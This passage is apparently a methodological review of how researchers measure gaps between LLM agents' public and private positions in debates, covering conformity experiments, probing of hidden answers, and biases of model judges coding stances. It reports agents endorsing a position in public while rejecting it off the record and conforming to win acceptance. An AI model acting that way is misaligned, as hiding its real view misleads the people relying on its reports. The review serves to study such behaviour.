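Two exclusion rules affect how far these results generalise. The researchers dropped one model's run on a medical benchmark because 3.3% of its replies had no public answer, above their limit of 2%. Setting such a limit is good practice. They also excluded models that often gave "off-rule" public answers, which matched neither the agent's private answer nor the visible majority. With two candidates and a clear majority, this can only happen when an agent privately agrees with the majority and publicly opposes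 it. The rule therefore removes models that often play devil's advocate. This is also a form of divergence, so a study of divergence in general should keep those models.

### Named and secret ballots

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied only who would see the agent's vote. They placed the agent in a meeting of 20 that had to choose a banana or an apple to display. They gave it a "current private preference" for one fruit and told it that several other people preferred the other. The agent then returned its vote in a fixed machine-readable format. The prompts differed in one sentence, which told the agent either that all members would see its name and vote (the named ballot) or that they wouldn't (the secret ballot).

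The conformity rate is the share of 120 generations in which the agent votes with the others, averaged over versions with the two fruits swapped. Subtracting the rate under a secret ballot from the rate under a named ballot estimates normative conformity, which is going along to be accepted rather than because the others might be right. With four other opinions in the prompt, four of six models conformed more when the ballot was named. Llama-3.1-70B reached 100% in the named ballot, so further pressure could not raise its rate. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to naming, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to any of these changes.

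The design shows that a single sentence about the audience can change an answer. It is less clear which sentence caused the change, because no version omitted both. Naming the ballot may have increased conformity, or the word "secret" may have reduced it. The 120 generations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model return nearly the same output each time, and the two Llama models ran at 0.1. More questions and wordings would have provided better evidence than more repeats.

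A secret vote still counts towards the group's decision, so an agent could vote for the banana just to settle the matter. And since the researchers assigned the private preference, the study can't show whether the discussion changed it. To measure that, they would need to ask a separate private question that has no effect on the outcome.

### How much a private answer can show

The wording of a private probe can also affect the agent's answer. Mansuri and colleagues ask for a "genuine" recommendation in the joint reply. *CortexDebate* (2025) presents the other agents' answers and asks for a new answer "using these answers as additional information". An agent could answer "keep it open" to the first question and "close it" to the second without contradicting itself, because the first asks for its own view and the second invites a conclusion from the discussion. Neither study compares the two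 wordings, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a pilot using both would take little work.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues describe a debate in which an agent on DeepSeek V3.2 endorsed a climate bill in all five public turns and chose "do not endorse" in all five off-the-record replies. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be random variation, but the off-the-record prompt itself could be producing the "do not endorse" replies, and repeating the same prompt can't rule that out.

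Ni and Zou instead examined the models' internal states. They used factual questions with an unstated middle step, called the bridge. In "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", the bridge is Spain. An agent first answered alone, and then up to five scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked for the bridge with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal state into words it is disposed to produce.

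They first tried to find the agent's preferred answer directly, using multiple-choice letters. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The method should still have found the agent's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Failing to find a private answer this way would therefore not have shown that the agent had none, so they turned to the bridge.

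Their main measure is how often the bridge was among the 100 top-ranked tokens (words or word pieces), minus the same rate for an unrelated control entity. For agents that gave in to three scripted agents, the results were:

| Model | Gave in | Bridge above control | Same, with earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
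| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The first two columns of figures are for agents that could see their earlier answer. Many that stated the majority's answer still represented the premise of their original one. But the last column shows that the bridge appears even when the agent can't see its earlier answer. The model may therefore simply compute "Spain" whenever it reads the question, rather than hold a hidden opinion. Ni and Zou say that representing a premise is not the same as believing it.

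The premise also doesn't always affect the answer. When the researchers strengthened the bridge inside the model, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened a control entity. Strengthening the bridge had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. A low reading is even harder to interpret, because agents ordered to state a particular answer often showed almost no trace of the bridge either. The method also needs a question with one known intermediate fact, which a dispute about closing a high street doesn't have.

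## Coding free text with a model judge

Researchers can use a model judge to code the messages that the other agents read. The judge receives one text at a time and returns one code from the codebook. It can also code off-the-record replies and private logs.

For the high street, the prompt could look like this:

> Proposal: The council should permanently close the high street to cars.
>
> Codes and rules: (the six codes with their examples, and rules 1 to 6)
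>
> Latest public message before this text, for reference only: (text)
>
> Text to code: (text)
>
> Copy the words that decide the code. Then return exactly one code.

Rule 7 is missing because it concerns absent outputs, which never reach the judge. The prompt gives the proposal as a full sentence, which is easy to write by hand when there are only a few questions. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of essays on public controversies, automated this step for 97 debates. One model call wrote out the supporting and opposing sides of each debate, and a second placed each essay on a five-step scale between them. If the first call gets the sides wrong, every essay in that debate is affected. One author independently coded 20 essays and agreed with the judge on 14, but that sample is too small to be reassuring, since a 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

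### How much context the judge needs

Under the codebook, a coder may use earlier turns to interpret a text but not to carry a position forward. With a model judge, researchers can enforce this by choosing which earlier turns to include in the prompt. To code "on those terms I back the closure", the judge needs the message that set out the terms, but A's earlier objections could bias it towards "against".

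Qian gave the judge the survey question, the message the agent was answering, and the reply. This seems like a good default, and it also works for private records if the judge gets the latest public message. The amount of context should be the same in both channels, or a difference in context could look like a difference in position.

Some evidence suggests that missing context makes a judge less stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had models score answers to two-part questions, but didn't show them the first part when they scored the second. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the scoring on identical input, its preference between two answers changed in 7.5% of comparisons for the second part and 5.4% for the first. Second parts may also be harder to score for other reasons. To check whether missing context affects the codes in a particular debate, researchers can run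 a pilot that codes fifty turns with one earlier message and again with three, then read the turns whose codes differ.

### What to hide from the judge

The judge's prompt should leave out the agent's role and model. If the prompt says that A speaks for the traders, the judge may code a vague turn as "against". The prompt should also omit the experimental condition, because a label such as "pressure to agree" suggests what the researchers expect to find. For measuring public–private divergence, the channel is the most important detail to omit, because a judge told that a reply is off the record may code an ambiguous sentence as dissent.

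The agent's own label also needs to stay out of the prompt. Otherwise the judge may repeat it, and agreement between the two would no longer be evidence about the text. Qian hid the agent's identity, tone instruction and label from the judge, and the two codes still differed in some replies. In two-member debates between copies of one model, the judge found more agreement in the text than the agent had reported in 7.2% of replies, and less in 1.5%. In debates between models from different developers, the judge found less agreement than reported in 9.9% of replies. Many of these are differences of degree, such as leaning versus strong agreement. But comparing a judge's code for a public turn with an agent's own private choice is still risky, because some of the divergence would come from switching coders, and its direction could depend on the models.

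Blinding is never complete. Qian didn't remove descriptions that agents gave of themselves inside their replies, and "still keep it open, not worth the fight" is recognisably a private remark. It is still better to remove only names and headings than to delete such phrases, because the codebook relies on wording like "my members want me to oppose this" to separate a role from a view. The stance judge in *Belief Engine* receives the speaker's name, which is harmless only if the name gives no hint of the speaker's side. Researchers can test the blinding by asking a model, in a separate call, to guess the channel of each text in a sample. If it is nearly always right, the judge could be using the same cues.

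The judge should code each text in a separate call, with the texts in shuffled order. A judge that reads A's public and private lines together may exaggerate the contrast between them or give them matching codes for consistency, and either would bias the measured divergence. The one good reason to show the judge two texts together is to ask directly whether the conclusion changed. Qian did this with pairs of position statements, giving the judge only the question, the options and the two texts. A second model agreed with the judge on 48 of 50 pairs. Direct comparison avoids combining the errors of two separate codes, but it produces no code for either text, so it supplements coding single turns.

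### Which model, and what it returns

A judge from the same family as the debating agents may share their habits. It might interpret a stock phrase such as "I can support moving forward" as the agents use it, rather than as a human reader would. Most evidence on favouritism comes from judgements of quality. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of four judges to rank its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B on a benchmark of user requests. The three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Ayyagari notes that a length limit cut off some answers, which the judges may have penalised differently.

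Qian avoided the problem by using Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Thinking Machines. On a sample of 50 replies, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same code as Gemini for 44, and an author agreed with Gemini on 43. The paper says the author "verified" the judge's labels. If the author could see them, 43 is probably too high, because it is easier to accept a plausible code than to arrive at it independently. The two models may also have agreed on some wrong codes because they misread the replies in the same way.

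Codes are easier to check if the judge must quote the text that supports each one. The argument extractor in *Belief Engine* returns supporting snippets with each argument, and a judge of positions can do the same. A program can then check that the quoted words occur in the text being coded. If they come from B's earlier message, the judge has coded the wrong speaker. A person reviewing the codes can also see if the judge mistook "I see why planners want it" for support. However, the quotation doesn't prove why the judge chose the code, and it should be optional for "no position", where there may be nothing to quote.

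The judge should reply in a fixed structure with a field for the code. When Ayyagari asked for verdicts in ordinary text, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model rambled until it hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed format brought failures close to zero. Ayyagari attributes the rambling partly to an unusually small reasoning allowance, so other setups may fail less often.

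For debates, it is probably better to have the judge reason before it picks a code. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten-token verdicts with long reasoned ones, using small open models that marked answers as correct or incorrect with access to a reference solution. Of the 13 judges tested both ways, 8 did better with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 did better with reasoning on general questions. The largest gain from reasoning was on a test of what pronouns refer to, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95%. Working out what "those terms" means in a debate is a similar task.

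Finally, the model version must stay fixed. Laddha and colleagues point out that hosted models can change without notice, and a change halfway through coding could look like a change in the agents. Ayyagari found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models on one benchmark. The study was also meant to include an older Gemini model, but it disappeared from the platform before the comparison could take place. The safest approach is to code all the texts in one batch and record the model version with every code. Researchers can also store an open model and run it again later.

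### A published confusion matrix

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) is one of the few studies that print a judge's errors in full, although it did not study debates. In each episode, a model answered a trivia question, a scripted user objected with a line such as "Are you certain about that?", and the model replied again. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, coded which answer the second reply committed to, or "retracted" if it committed to none.

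One of the authors then coded 200 episodes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The rows give the human codes:

| Human code | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Judge: retracted | Judge: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 63 | 2 | 2 | 73 |
| Retracted | 2 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 79 | 80 | 29 | 12 | 200 |

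The two coders agreed on 162 episodes, or 81.0%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.707, just above the minimum of 0.70 the researchers had set in advance.

The first row matters most for a study of position change. Of the 92 replies that the human read as correct, the judge coded 14 (15%) as committing to a wrong answer and 8 (9%) as retracted or unclear, two categories that the study combines as abandonment. At these rates, if 100 models all kept their correct answers under pressure, the judge would still report about 15 switches to a wrong answer and 9 abandonments. The judge made the opposite error less often, coding 6 of the 73 incorrect replies (8%) as correct.

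These rates are rough: with 92 replies, the 15% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%. A few of the 92 replies may also correct a mistake in the first answer, so the row may include answers that the model didn't hold. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that their capitulation rates are upper bounds. But both models in the sample are small, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the study's main claims are about larger models, whose replies the judge may misread in other ways.

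The judge overused the code "unclear". Of the 12 replies it coded this way, the human found only 3 unclear and 7 plainly correct. The study leaves such episodes out when it calculates how often models switched to a wrong answer, so correct answers drop out of the denominator. Among the 92 correct replies, for example, dropping those that the judge coded as retracted or unclear raises the share of false switches from 14 of 92 to 14 of 84. A debate study could lose hedged turns in the same way if the judge codes them as "unreadable". It is therefore worth having a person read every text with that code, since there are rarely many.

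The judge was much better at recognising retractions, agreeing with the human on 26 of 30, but the category was too broad. When the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends and never returned to the question. In a second pass over the replies coded as retractions, between 50% and 99%, depending on the model, were responses of this kind to the wording of the objection. A high kappa doesn't rule out this problem, because two coders can agree on a code that combines different behaviours.

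The errors may also vary with the experimental condition. The coders disagreed on 31% of episodes with a simple objection, but on 12% of those in which the user cited an authority. With about 50 episodes per type, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091). If it isn't, a comparison between types of pressure would partly reflect the judge's errors.

The human codes are also limited because the annotator knew the study's hypotheses and used the same rubric as the judge. Aamir and Bin Adil accept that their check shows whether the judge applies the rubric consistently, but not whether the rubric is right.

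### The same judge on the same text

Even with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0, a judge isn't fully repeatable. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical input. The task was to pick the better of two answers, so the figures may not carry over to positions. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same item, averaged over all items. If a of the ten runs give one verdict and the rest give another, the flip rate for that item is

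a × (10 − a) / 45

because ten runs form 45 pairs. A single dissenting run gives 20%, and an even split gives 56%. These are the averages on two benchmarks:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini's average flip rate of about 5% comes from a small share of items. On Arena-Hard, 87.5% of items received the same verdict in all ten runs, while two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on the rest. Those items are probably close calls, which in a debate would often be hedged turns. Newer models have since replaced all four judges, but the four differed enough that anyone using a judge should measure its flip rate on their own texts.

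The instability hardly affected overall results. None of the ten models compared went from winning to losing against the baseline between runs. Measurements of position change are more susceptible because each one compares two individual codes. If an agent sent identical messages in two turns and a judge with a 5% flip rate coded each message once, about 5% of such pairs would show a false position change.

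Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. For coding, the most common result can serve as the code, and a person should check the texts where the runs differ. If each run has a 20% chance of returning the less common of two codes, the majority of five runs will return that code only 6% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this rises to 32%, so repetition helps least with the texts that are hardest to code.

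Repeating the coding also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most stable judge in Ayyagari's tests, but it disagreed with the human on 19% of Aamir and Bin Adil's episodes. The tasks differ, but running it five times would probably have reproduced most of those disagreements. Adding other judges doesn't necessarily help either. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, the best majority vote of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and letting judges debate their verdicts lowered accuracy in every setup.

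### Planted positions

Another way to test a judge is to give it texts whose positions the researchers chose. They tell an agent which side to take and how strongly, the agent writes a comment, and the judge has to identify the position from the comment alone. This takes few resources and can cover positions that are rare in real debates.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes this test in its simulation of a town debating rail and roads. A program stores each agent's position as a number from 0 (keep the roads) to 1 (expand rail). It converts the number into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the agent expresses that position in one or two sentences without figures. A judge running on the same model then rates those sentences from 0 to 1.

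The "perfect rank-order recovery" in the study's abstract refers to the agents' stubbornness, meaning how little each message moves them. The researchers set stubbornness to seven levels and recovered the correct order of the levels from how positions moved. For the positions themselves, the judge's numbers correlated with the planted numbers at 0.94 to 0.97 across four models.

That is high, but a correlation ignores constant shifts. A judge that placed every comment 0.15 too close to the roads side would still have a correlation of 1. If the codebook counted values from 0.4 to 0.6 as hedged, the same judge would code a perfectly balanced comment as support for roads. The study found such distortions. The two GPT models made moderate positions more extreme on both sides. Llama 4 Scout shifted everything somewhat towards roads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only positions on the roads side,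 so a planted 0.35 came back as 0.24.

In the simulation these errors accumulate, because the agents update their positions from the judge's readings. Easily persuaded agents whose average position started at 0.50 ended at 0.50 and 0.44 with the GPT models, 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. A judge that codes a finished transcript doesn't feed its errors back into the debate, but it could still misread every turn in the same direction. The researchers had adjusted each judge using 100 comments labelled by one person. This adjustment only raises or lowers a judge's confidence equally on both sides, so it can't remove a lean towards one side.

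*Belief Engine* includes a similar test with more topics. GPT-4o-mini wrote three responses at each of 21 positions from −1 to 1 on ten proposals, and GPT-5.4-mini scored all 630. The scores had a correlation of 0.959 with the assigned positions, an average error of 0.144, and a slope of 0.928, which means they were slightly compressed towards the middle. These figures use the mean of the three responses at each position, so the error for a single response is probably larger. The slope for individual topics ranged from 0.849 for adopting atheism to 0.985 for whether social media does more harm than good.

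An instructed position is still an imperfect reference, because the test combines the writer's errors with the judge's. If Llama is told to express a balanced view but writes a comment that favours roads, a judge that codes the comment as favouring roads is right, but the test counts an error. The errors can also cancel out, as when a writer exaggerates a position and a judge understates it. To separate the two sources of error, researchers can have two models write comments and two models judge all of them. If Llama's comments lean towards roads under both judges while the other writer's don't, the writing is the likely source. If both writers' comments lean towards roads only when Llama judges them, the likely source is the judging. Both judges could still share a bias, so people should code some of the comments as well.

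Planted comments are also easier to read than debate turns, which may open with a paragraph of courtesy and concessions before stating a position. Length and polish can change how a judge reads a text even when the position is the same. A harder and more useful test would plant the codebook's own categories in texts of realistic length, including conditional support ("back the closure only if traders are compensated", when no compensation scheme has been offered) and questions that take no side. This would produce a confusion matrix for the codes that the study will use, though the error rates would probably be lower than on real debate turns.

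## How writing style distorts a judge's reading

Public turns and private records often differ in style as well as in position. In turn 3 of the high-street debate, agent A's public message is a courteous, complete sentence, while its private record is a blunt fragment. A model judge that reacts to style will make different errors in the two channels, so part of any measured divergence may come from the judge's errors.

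Style could mislead a judge into rating fluent text as better argued, reading courteous text as agreement, or treating a fragment as unclear or as supporting a side that it doesn't support.

Researchers should first measure whether the public and private channels differ in style by counting words, hedges and thanks in each, which takes a few minutes. Public turns aren't always more polite. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), agents' discussion messages contained fewer hedges and fewer expressions of positive emotion than the reflections they wrote alone.

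High overall accuracy doesn't rule out bias. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) agreed with their codes 90.9% of the time. But for many codes, ChatGPT's errors were related to characteristics of the speaker, such as refugee status, gender and education. The sociologists' codes showed refugees expressing low educational ambitions more often than hosts, but with ChatGPT's codes the difference was reversed and no longer statistically significant.

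That model is long obsolete, and the study didn't separate how people spoke from what they said, but its check is still useful. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether the model's errors depended on who was speaking, and a debate study can test in the same way whether errors depend on the channel. Such dependence also matters when estimates are later corrected for misclassification. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the Israel–Gaza war, warns that its corrected estimates assume stable misclassification rates. A change in style could alter those rates.

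### Polished and confident writing

Most research on style and model judges concerns ratings of quality. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, and instructed it not to change the scientific content. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones had 0.8. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

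All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by ratios ranging from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on Claude's scores, 21% of the papers would have been accepted only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Hedges seem to matter more than emphatic words. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three tested models gave, while removing the emphatic words had a clear effect only on Claude's scores.

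Other aspects of polish made little difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also produced versions with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native English writers. The reviewers' preferences ranged from 0.9 to 1.3 in favour of the native versions, and none was statistically significant.

Judges differ in how they respond to length and formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that should have tied. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. When one answer was padded to almost three times its length, scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Formatting had a larger effect. Four judges strongly preferred answers with markdown, the symbols that produce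 headings and bullet points, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of those pairs, two people chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. These models are no longer current, but debating agents still often format their public messages, so it is worth having a program strip the markdown from both channels before coding.

It is unclear how much of this applies to positions. A judge can rate a message highly without changing how it codes the side the message takes, so polish should rarely turn "against" into "for". Polish is more likely to affect codes that differ by degree, such as "for" and "hedged", or "leaning agree" and "strongly agree". For these codes, some of the wording is part of the content. "I would probably close it" is a weaker commitment than "Close it", and a judge that codes them differently may be right.

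Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, directly tested whether writing style affects position labels. They grouped posts from a debating website and tweets about politicians by reading difficulty, had five models label each text as in favour or against, and measured the gap between groups in how often each model recognised texts that truly took a given side. The average gap across topics, ignoring direction, was between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model. In the most extreme case, Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in other posts.

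The direction of the error varied with the topic. Several models tended to read complex posts as opposing marijuana but as supporting Barack Obama, so no single correction for complex writing would work across debates. The study compared different posts rather than two versions of the same post, so the simple and complex posts may also have differed in how clearly they argued. Its models, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Mistral, are old.

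The same study found very little bias between African American English and Standard American English, with average gaps of 0.04 to 0.09. Some of that is probably chance, because only 339 tweets were in African American English and the averages ignore direction, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), by contrast, found that 19 models rated the same content as angrier, more toxic and less professional when it was written in African American English. Dialect may affect ratings of tone more than it affects which side a judge assigns, but the two studies used different models and designs, so they can't show whether this explains the difference.

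### Courtesy read as agreement

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of courtesy. The study used Reddit comments telling people that they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote each comment to keep the verdict but sound more receptive, for example by acknowledging the other person's view and stressing points of agreement. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on social sycophancy, a measure of undue deference to the user.

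The distortion comes partly from the codes, not only from the judge's mistakes. The sycophancy score is the sum of four yes-or-no codes, including one for validating the user and one for positivity, and courteous disagreement often meets both. The codes therefore measured manner, even though researchers use them as signs of deference. A debate codebook could have the same problem if it included a question such as "Is the agent supportive?", because A's thanks for a well-prepared proposal might count as a yes. Asking which side the message takes on closure avoids this.

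Even when asked the right question, a judge can confuse tone with position. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of posts about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, a model misclassified some neutral reports as support because of their positive wording. A debater might similarly write "The council has produced an impressive traffic study", which takes no side on closure.

Courteous opponents often begin with a concession, which can also mislead a judge. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) built a test from arguments on 100 controversial topics and found that models misclassified texts that concede a point to the other side before arguing against it. One text grants that the comics publisher Marvel may be good at stories about teams, then argues that its rival DC has better characters. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would code this text as favoring Marvel. Public turns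 probably contain more such openings than private records, so this error would make agents look more agreeable in public.

Judges can also miss criticism that a speaker only hints at. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a politeness judge on 135 pieces of feedback about other people's performances. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. The human annotators had the advantage of knowing the speaker's true opinion, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism when the speaker had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3.

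In a debate study, that advantage would cause errors, which is another reason to hide the other channel from coders. Under the high-street codebook, coders record no position for "The proposal is interesting", whatever A writes in private.

### Short and broken text

Private records may have the opposite problem of too little text to interpret. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the surface of a text deteriorates. They used 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question asks who lacked stamina after two employees work a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. A judge coded each response as pointing to the first person, the second person or neither. These codes resemble "for", "against" and "no position".

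The researchers then damaged the responses with typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, a set of colloquial particles, or a combination of the first three. They compared each judge's new code with its own code for the clean text. With typos in about 30% of words, Llama-3.1-8B moved 240 responses from neither person to one of them and only 2 the other way. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined noise at the same setting gave these results:

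| Judge | From no side to a side | From a side to none | From one side to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 0 | 183 |
| Qwen3-8B | 178 | 19 | 45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 38 | 13 |

Noise mainly led the two weaker judges to code neutral responses as taking a position. According to Ryu and colleagues, this is probably because a judge must understand the whole response to code it as neutral, while a single surviving phrase can be enough to suggest a side. Of Llama's 288 new positions, 258 were for the second person, whom it had already favoured on clean text. In a debate, a judge with a similar bias could code uncommitted private notes mostly as opposition or mostly as support.

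The judges' prompt may have contributed, because it set a higher bar for neutrality than for taking a side. Judges could assign a side if the response supported it "implicitly or explicitly", but the neutral code required a text that "remains completely neutral" or an equivalent statement. The study used one prompt for all judges, so it can't show how much this mattered.

The result also doesn't apply directly to private records, because language models rarely make typing errors and A's notes are terse but correctly spelled. The most similar condition is probably the one that removed some punctuation and capital letters, which changed 0.7% to 4.3% of codes. The researchers didn't have people confirm that the damaged texts kept their meaning. All 3,822 items came from 42 question templates, so the sample is less varied than it looks, although the imbalance for Llama held in 41 of them. With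 a recent, capable judge, surface damage alone is probably a small problem.

Missing information may be a larger problem. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a tweet from a dataset about abortion that models coded as having no stance. Once they saw two more tweets by the same person, they coded the author as against legalisation. Human annotators did the same. The first code was right for the single tweet, which didn't mention abortion. Likewise, if A's private record were just "not worth the fight", a judge could fairly code it as "no position" or "unreadable". Asking for a full sentence in the private prompt would remedy this.

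Even a judge with no preference for polished prose can make more errors in one channel than another if the text there is more ambiguous. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, across four annotation tasks, models' agreement with human annotators depended mainly on how much the annotators disagreed among themselves, not on their demographic group. If fragments are harder for everyone to interpret, the judge will make more mistakes in the private channel.

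### The style-swap test

Comparing the judge with human codes in each channel shows whether its error rates differ, but not whether style is the reason, since the channels also contain different positions. A style swap holds the position constant. The procedure is simple:

1. Draw about 220 private records at random, so that at least 200 are likely to remain after the checks.
2. Have a model rewrite each one in the style of the public turns, with their typical length, courtesy and formatting, and with the same position and conditions.
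3. Have people code the originals and the rewrites without knowing which belong together, and keep the pairs that receive the same code.
4. Have the judge code both versions in separate calls, and count the changes in each direction.

For example, a rewrite of "still keep it open, not worth the fight" could read, "I appreciate the work behind this proposal, and I understand the wish for a quieter street. I still think it should stay open to cars, though I will not press the point." Adding "but I could accept a compromise" would make the position hedged, so the two versions would no longer differ only in style.

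People should check the edited records thoroughly. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check for a loss of quality, with three ratings for each pair. To check whether the position has changed, it is better to code the two versions separately, because comparing them side by side invites people to say that nothing has changed. The researchers should also report how many pairs they dropped, because the remaining pairs will tend to be the clearest, and the test may therefore underestimate the effect on ambiguous records.

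Suppose, in a constructed result, that 200 pairs remain. Moves from "against" towards "for" count as moves towards endorsement, with "hedged" and "no position" both in the middle. The judge changes its code for 36 records:

| Code for the original | Code for the rewrite | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Hedged | 19 |
| Hedged | For | 8 |
| Against | For | 3 |
| For | Hedged | 4 |
| Hedged | Against | 2 |

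That makes 30 moves towards endorsement and 6 away from it. If u is the number of moves towards endorsement, v the number away and n the number of pairs, then

net shift = (u − v) / n = (30 − 6) / 200 = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. The standard error is

√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

which is about 0.029 here, so a 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. The net shift counts every move equally, and it doesn't mean that 12 points more of the records now support closure. The share coded "for" rises by only 3.5 points. "Hedged" rises by 6.5 points, and "against" falls by 10.

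Some codes would change even without a rewrite, so the judge should code the originals twice. If 5% of its codes differ between runs, that would account for about 10 of the 36 changes. Those 10 would probably split fairly evenly between the two directions, so they could explain the 6 moves away from endorsement but not the 30 towards it.

Swapping in the other direction, by shortening public turns to the style of private records, also helps because the errors may differ between the two directions. If the test finds a shift, further rewrites that change only length or only courtesy can show which one caused it.

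A result near zero is convincing only if the test could have found an effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this by telling three reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style. GPT-5.5's preference for the native versions then rose from 1.3 to 6.8. A debate researcher could tell the judge to treat courtesy as a sign of agreement and check whether the net shift grows. If the shift doesn't grow, the rewrites are probably too similar to the originals.

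### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have a model rewrite both channels in one plain style before the judge sees them. A public paragraph of thanks and objections and a private "keep it open" would both become "The street should stay open to cars". But the rewriting model must first interpret each text, so it can make the same mistakes as the judge, and they are harder to notice at that stage. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, raises the possibility that the models' tendency towards a positive tone turns an argument against something into one in favour. A plain rewrite may also lose a condition or make a vague fragment definite. The researchers would need an extra model call for every text and people to check a sample from each channel.

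Extracting the claim is less invasive. One call copies the words that answer the debated question, and a second call codes only those words. This removes most of the polite wording and the difference in length. However, the extractor may copy a concession instead of the conclusion, or copy "I can support moving forward" without "if traders are compensated". The codebook in *Argument Collapse* suggests a way to reduce the first error, because it labels concessions separately from the main claim. A paragraph that calls an emotional reaction understandable and then rejects the policy receives both labels. An extractor could likewise return the concession, the conclusion and any condition in separate fields. These fields should be optional, like the judge's supporting quotation.

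Changing the codebook is the easiest fix. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) prompts the judge to consider "ideas and commitments, not politeness, tone matching, or repeated wording". That instruction would fit the high-street codebook, which already tells coders to ignore courtesy. The study's stance rules would not fit, because they count conditional support as agreement and offer no neutral label.

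*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) allows a fragment to be coded "support" or "oppose" only if it states the position or implies it strongly and unambiguously. This should reduce invented positions, but it could also make a judge miss real ones. The high-street codebook lets reasons on one side imply a position, while a strict judge might code "shops would lose customers" as having none. If private records contain more of these incomplete arguments, the stricter wording could create a new difference between the channels.

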